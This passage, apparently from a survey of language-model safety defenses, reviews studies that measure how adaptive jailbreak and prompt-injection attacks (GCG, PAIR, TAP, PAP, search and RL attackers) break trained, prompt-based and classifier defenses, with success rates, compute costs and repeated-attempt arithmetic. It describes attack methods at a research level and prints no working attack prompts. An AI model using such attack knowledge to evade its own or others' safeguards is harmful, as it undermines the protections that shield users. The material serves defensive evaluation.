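The OPSA results allow a rough comparison between the trained student and a fully prompted teacher. R1-Distill-1.5B gave harmful answers to 88% of HarmBench requests, and the chosen prompt made the answers to 54% of requests safe. The prompted teacher would therefore still give harmful answers to at least 34%, compared with 25% for the trained student. The student may have become safer than its teacher, perhaps because what it learned on some requests carried over to others. The estimate is shaky because it combines separate measurements, and the same calculation for Qwen3-1.7B gives a negative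 number.

As with Meta's preprompts, the limit probably matters most for jailbreaks that work despite the safety prompt. OPSA makes these failures less likely by telling the teacher that a request is harmful, but this works only for requests that someone has already labeled.

Reinforcement learning, the last stage of deliberative alignment, can make the student better than the prompted model because it rewards the student's best answers, including ones the prompted model would rarely give. The quality of the result depends on whether the reward model gives better answers higher scores.

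## Results against adaptive attackers and in deployed models

The designers of a defense usually test it themselves, often against attacks they chose in advance. In October 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations tried to break twelve published defenses. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that their attacks had success rates above 90% against most of the twelve, while most of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

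### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attacker

The team used four kinds of attacker. The first follows the model's gradients, as GCG does. The second is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It is given an explanation of how the defense works, submits a prompt, receives the reply and a score, and tries again, with five tries per session and 32 sessions per request. The third is a search in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites the most promising attempts, for up to 800 queries per task. The fourth is a group of more than 500 people who took part in an online contest with $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the team chose the attackers it thought most likely to succeed.

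Three of the twelve defenses change how the model is trained.

| Defense | Attack it is meant to stop | Attacker | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Jailbreaks | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Prompt injection | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| Meta-SecAlign 70B | Prompt injection | Search | 96% |

The other nine defenses add instructions to the prompt, screen text with a separate detector, or run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly can't anticipate. None of the twelve defenses uses data filtering or safety context distillation, so the results don't cover those methods.

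Meta-SecAlign's designers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed injections. Nasr and colleagues measured 5% when they ran a fixed injection themselves, and 96% when they used their search against the same model. Nearly all of the difference between 2% and 96% therefore comes from the attacker.

That 96% is the share of tasks on which at least one of up to 800 queries worked. The median successful search needed 37 queries, about two and a half times the 14 needed against Llama 3.3 70B, the model from which Meta-SecAlign was built. Nasr and colleagues call this essentially no protection, which is fair for an attacker who can test injections before using them. Someone who plants an injection on a web page may never see how a stranger's agent responds to it, but they can test it on their own copy of Meta-SecAlign because the weights are public.

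Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the figures across defenses. The tests differed because they kept each defense's original one where they could, and the attackers differed too, so 96% and 100% don't show that Meta-SecAlign is the stronger defense. They also deliberately gave their attackers large budgets, to test whether a defense could be broken, not how much effort that would take. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can break in a day isn't secure in the cryptographic sense.

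A larger budget might have led to even more successful attacks. The search program succeeded in 69% of the 29 scenarios that human contestants also attacked, while the contestants collectively succeeded in all of them. Among contestants who tried every scenario, the best succeeded in 75%.

The team allows one exception, arguing that adversarial training gives meaningful robustness when the program optimizes new attacks inside the training loop, but only against the kinds of attack used there. The evidence it cites comes from image classifiers, but two results from language models also support the argument. R2D2 resisted GCG, the attack in its training loop, much better than it resisted PAIR, and SecPO's search for injections made Meta-SecAlign much harder to break with adaptive attacks. Circuit breaking doesn't fit the argument neatly, because it trains on harmful answers instead of attacks.

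### What an attack costs

A defense that can't stop a determined attacker may still make attacks too expensive for most people. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measured this cost in floating-point operations, the individual calculations a processor performs. Reading or writing text takes roughly:

operations ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens

A model with 8 billion parameters needs about 4 trillion operations (4 TFLOPs) to process 250 tokens. GCG tests 128 candidate changes at each step, so it uses far more compute per step than a ready-made jailbreak template, and counting both attacks as "one query" hides that difference.

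The team's main measure is the average compute an attack has used per request by the time it has succeeded on half of them. The team applied this measure to Tulu 3, a model based on Llama 3.1 8B with a public copy from each stage of post-training. The last stage, RLVR, is reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

| Tulu 3 8B | Compute for GCG | Compute for PAIR | Compute for templates | ASR, GCG / PAIR / templates |
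|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59 TFLOPs | 11 TFLOPs | 9 TFLOPs | 100% / 100% / 100% |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | Not reached | Not reached | 52 TFLOPs | 31% / 42% / 50% |
| After DPO | 521 TFLOPs | 80 TFLOPs | 41 TFLOPs | 52% / 75% / 67% |
| After RLVR | 504 TFLOPs | 72 TFLOPs | 26 TFLOPs | 54% / 79% / 90% |

Fine-tuning on example answers gave the most robust model, and later training undid part of the gain. The final model was still harder to attack than the base model, but templates worked on 90% of requests, up from 50% two stages earlier. Ehghaghi and colleagues suspect that the DPO data contained too few attacks and that RLVR's all-or-nothing rewards did little to reinforce careful refusals, but they didn't test either explanation. A developer who measures a defense right after adding it may therefore overestimate how robust the released model will be.

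Safety training can also make a model less robust to some attacks. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training lowered the attack success rate (ASR) of PAIR from 98% to 75% and that of templates from 86% to 83%, but it raised the ASR of GCG from 36% to 67%. Ehghaghi and colleagues point out that the safety training used natural-language attacks, while GCG finds strings that nobody would write.

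The protection also varied by subject. Template attacks took about five times as much compute to succeed on half of the harassment requests as on half of the cybercrime requests. An average over all subjects could therefore hide weak protection in the most important subject.

Attacking Qwen2.5 models with GCG took 20 times as much compute at 7 billion parameters as at 0.5 billion. Most of that increase comes from model size rather than better refusals, because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters and each attack step takes roughly 15 times as much compute. With templates, the compute needed rose only 2.8-fold.

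None of these attacks took much computation in absolute terms. A GCG run on 200 requests took 3 to 10 hours on one processor, or about one to three minutes per request. An attacker can also optimize the strings on a different model from the target. Strings optimized on a model with half a billion parameters succeeded on 15% of requests to Qwen3-8B.

The experiment stopped each attack after ten steps, though GCG normally runs for 500, so "not reached" in the table means only that ten steps weren't enough. It also didn't test attacks designed to defeat a particular defense. The costs are therefore more useful for comparing models than for estimating what a serious attacker would have to spend.

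### Circuit breaking against thirteen attacks

Security Cube, a benchmark that Xu and colleagues published in May 2026, measures how well a defense stops attacks, the resources it needs to run and its effect on ordinary tasks. They tested five defenses against 13 jailbreak methods on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. Of the five, only circuit breaking changes the model's training. The table shows each defense's average success rate over the 13 attacks.

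| Defense | What it does | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B | Extra tokens | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breaking | Retrains the model | 71% | 77% | 0 | 0.2 s |
| SelfReminder | Adds a safety prompt | 31% | 91% | 87 | 1.4 s |
| Llama Guard | Screens prompts | 69% | 58% | 636 | 0.8 s |
| Hidden State Guard | Screens internal activations | 88% | 92% | 298 | 3.2 s |
| Aligner | Rewrites answers | 45% | 39% | 2,279 | 29.7 s |

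Circuit breaking worked about equally well on both models and added almost no compute at run time. The safety prompt helped Llama a great deal but Mistral very little, probably because Mistral had less safety training for the prompt to reinforce.

Some individual results were worse than the averages. On Llama, circuit breaking stopped only 24% of the previously successful attacks from ActorBreaker, which spreads a request over several turns. Against CodeAttacker, which presents the request as a programming task, it lowered the attack success rate from 57.5% to 41%. Zou and colleagues had designed circuit breaking for single exchanges, so the weak result against ActorBreaker isn't surprising.

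It also slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary tasks. Aligner reduced accuracy more because it sometimes changed correct answers to wrong ones. The tasks covered logic, mathematics and factual questions, so they wouldn't reveal an increase in false refusals.

Circuit breaking stops roughly three quarters of attacks here but none in the study by Nasr and colleagues, who gave their attacker a description of the defense and trained it on the defended model. Several of the 13 methods here revise their prompts after reading the model's replies, but nobody redesigned them to defeat circuit breaking. Xu and colleagues say that defenses based on internal representations still need to be tested against attacks designed to defeat them. That applies equally to Hidden State Guard, which has the best scores in the table.

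### What a 1% success rate allows

Suppose that a single attempt succeeds with probability p and that attempts are independent. All n attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so:

probability of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p = 1%, an attacker who makes n = 100 attempts has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| ASR per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
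|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 99.4% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

Cutting the attack success rate to a tenth means the attacker needs about ten times as many tries. This is an obstacle for a person typing prompts by hand, but not for a program. Contestants beat every challenge in the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, including one with OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini in which only 0.2% of submissions succeeded.

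Real attack attempts are rarely independent. A 1% attack success rate (ASR) could mean that every harmful request works one time in a hundred, or that one request in a hundred works every time and the others never do. Retrying helps in the first case, but in the second it helps only if the attacker changes the method. A single percentage doesn't distinguish the two cases, so a developer should also report how many harmful requests succeed within a stated number of attempts.

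In its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported how often prompt injection succeeded over repeated attempts. According to VentureBeat, when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface with no extra safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, the attacker would have reached 78.6% after about eight. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, and in about a fifth of them all 200 attempts failed. In a restricted coding environment, none of the 200 attempts worked.

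The number of attempts an attacker can make also depends on who runs the model. A company can suspend an account that keeps sending suspicious requests, but an attacker who has downloaded the weights can keep trying without that risk.

### Three Claude models under automated attack

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), Nicola Franco tested three of Anthropic's deployed models through their public interface, using the same 7,826 harmful requests and two attacks, TAP and PAP, on each. PAP rewrites each request once to make it more persuasive and, unlike TAP, gets no feedback. Five language models from different companies judged the answers, and an attack counted as successful only if at least four agreed that it was.

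| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASR, both attacks together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| ASR, TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| ASR, PAP | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Attempts that received any answer | 91.0% | 56.1% | 76.4% |
| ASR among answered attempts, TAP | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| ASR among answered attempts, PAP | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models, had the highest attack success rate. Fable 5's advantage came partly from returning nothing to 44% of attempts. When it did answer, TAP succeeded almost as often against it as against Opus 4.8. Under PAP, however, its advantage remained, and Fable 5.1 did far worse than Fable 5.

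The comparison with Fable 5.1 is flawed because Franco used a newer language model to write the attacks on it. He argues that a stronger attacker should have raised the success rates of both attacks by similar amounts, but the increase was mostly in PAP. This argument isn't fully convincing, because PAP gets one try and no feedback, so its success may depend more on how well the attacking model writes. Repeating the Fable 5 test with the newer attacker would settle the question, but Franco hasn't done this.

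The results also depend on the judges. Of the answers sent to the panel, GPT-6 Astra Pro rated 66.5% harmful and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20%. Fable 5 had the lowest ASR however many votes Franco required to count an answer as harmful, but Opus 4.8 had the highest if one or two were enough. Simpler judges can make large errors. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, first measured an ASR of 40.8% for Llama 3.1 8B with a program that looked for standard refusal phrases but missed those written with curly apostrophes. The ASR was 18.4% when a language model judged the answers.

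Franco also tried static attacks, which use fixed disguises such as encodings and ready-made role-play, about 47,000 times each on the deployed models Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. They succeeded in 0.17% and 0.04% of attempts, respectively. Testing only these attacks would have made both models look almost impossible to break.

Results on individual subjects varied much more than the totals. Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of attacks that sought help with psychological manipulation, but it did better than Fable 5 on child safety under TAP, where the attack success rate fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. A new version can be safer on one subject and less safe on another, so an older version's results are a poor guide to how the new one will do on a given subject.

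### From minutes to hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long its experts need to jailbreak a model. Xander Davies, who leads its red team, reported in *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) that the team had jailbroken every system it tested, but that for some models the time needed had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months. UKTN (2025) gives the improvement as roughly 40-fold, citing AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

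Those times are for finding a universal jailbreak, which works on many different requests. The seven hours are therefore spent only once, and anyone who learns the method can reuse it until the developer blocks it.

The time an attack takes also depends on what the attacker wants. Davies says his team needed about five hours to get one model to help with biological misuse, and about ten minutes to get it to help with other harmful requests. The developer had presumably put most of its effort into preventing biological misuse.

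More recent tests show the same pattern of slower but successful attacks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reported that Davies's team had needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. An automated test by the research group FAR.AI was more encouraging. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* explains that the group broke known jailbreaks into their basic parts, recombined them and ran several hundred thousand prompts. It found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models, but a program that recombines known parts can miss a new idea that a human expert might have.

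Prompt injection has also become harder, at least in coding. Digital Applied (2026), summarizing Anthropic's June 2026 system card, reports that adaptive attacks had a success rate of 0.41% against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Opus 4.8, with 200 attempts per scenario.

### Which defense deserves the credit

Davies attributes the progress to effort and investment, such as adding separate classifiers around a model or training it more for robustness. In his data, more capable models weren't reliably harder to jailbreak, and capability explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance. But a tester who sees only the final answer usually can't tell whether the model refused because of its training or a classifier intervened.

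Anthropic's Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) and, for the 5.1 models, their *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026). In Franco's tests, attacks on cybersecurity succeeded 9.24% of the time against Opus 4.8, 0.28% against Fable 5 and 1.17% against Fable 5.1. The extra safeguards could account for much of that difference and for some of the empty replies, in which case Franco's figures measure the model and its safeguards together.

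A company can change these safeguards without retraining the model. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Fable 5 returned to the market in July 2026 with a new classifier that blocks one known jailbreak technique "in over 99% of cases". Tests of Fable 5 before and after that change could give very different results. Because Anthropic already knew about the technique, the 99% figure is closer to a static test result than an adaptive one.

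Anthropic reports in its system card for Opus 5 that the model handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where the system prompt includes safety instructions, than through the API without a system prompt. Anyone publishing a score for Opus 5 therefore needs to specify which setup they tested.

Testers can measure the effect of a runtime defense by comparing results with and without it. In the graphical-interface test of Opus 4.6, safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. When Nasr and colleagues added the PIGuard detector to Meta-SecAlign, the search attack's success rate fell from 96% to 64%. The share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed also fell, from 73% to 38%, so much of the added security came from the agent doing less.

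The effect of a training defense is harder to isolate, because nobody can switch the defense off in a finished model. The developer has to train a second version without it and attack both. Moonshot did this to measure the effect of its filter on Kimi K3.1 Pro. Comparing two released models, such as GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6, can't replace this test.
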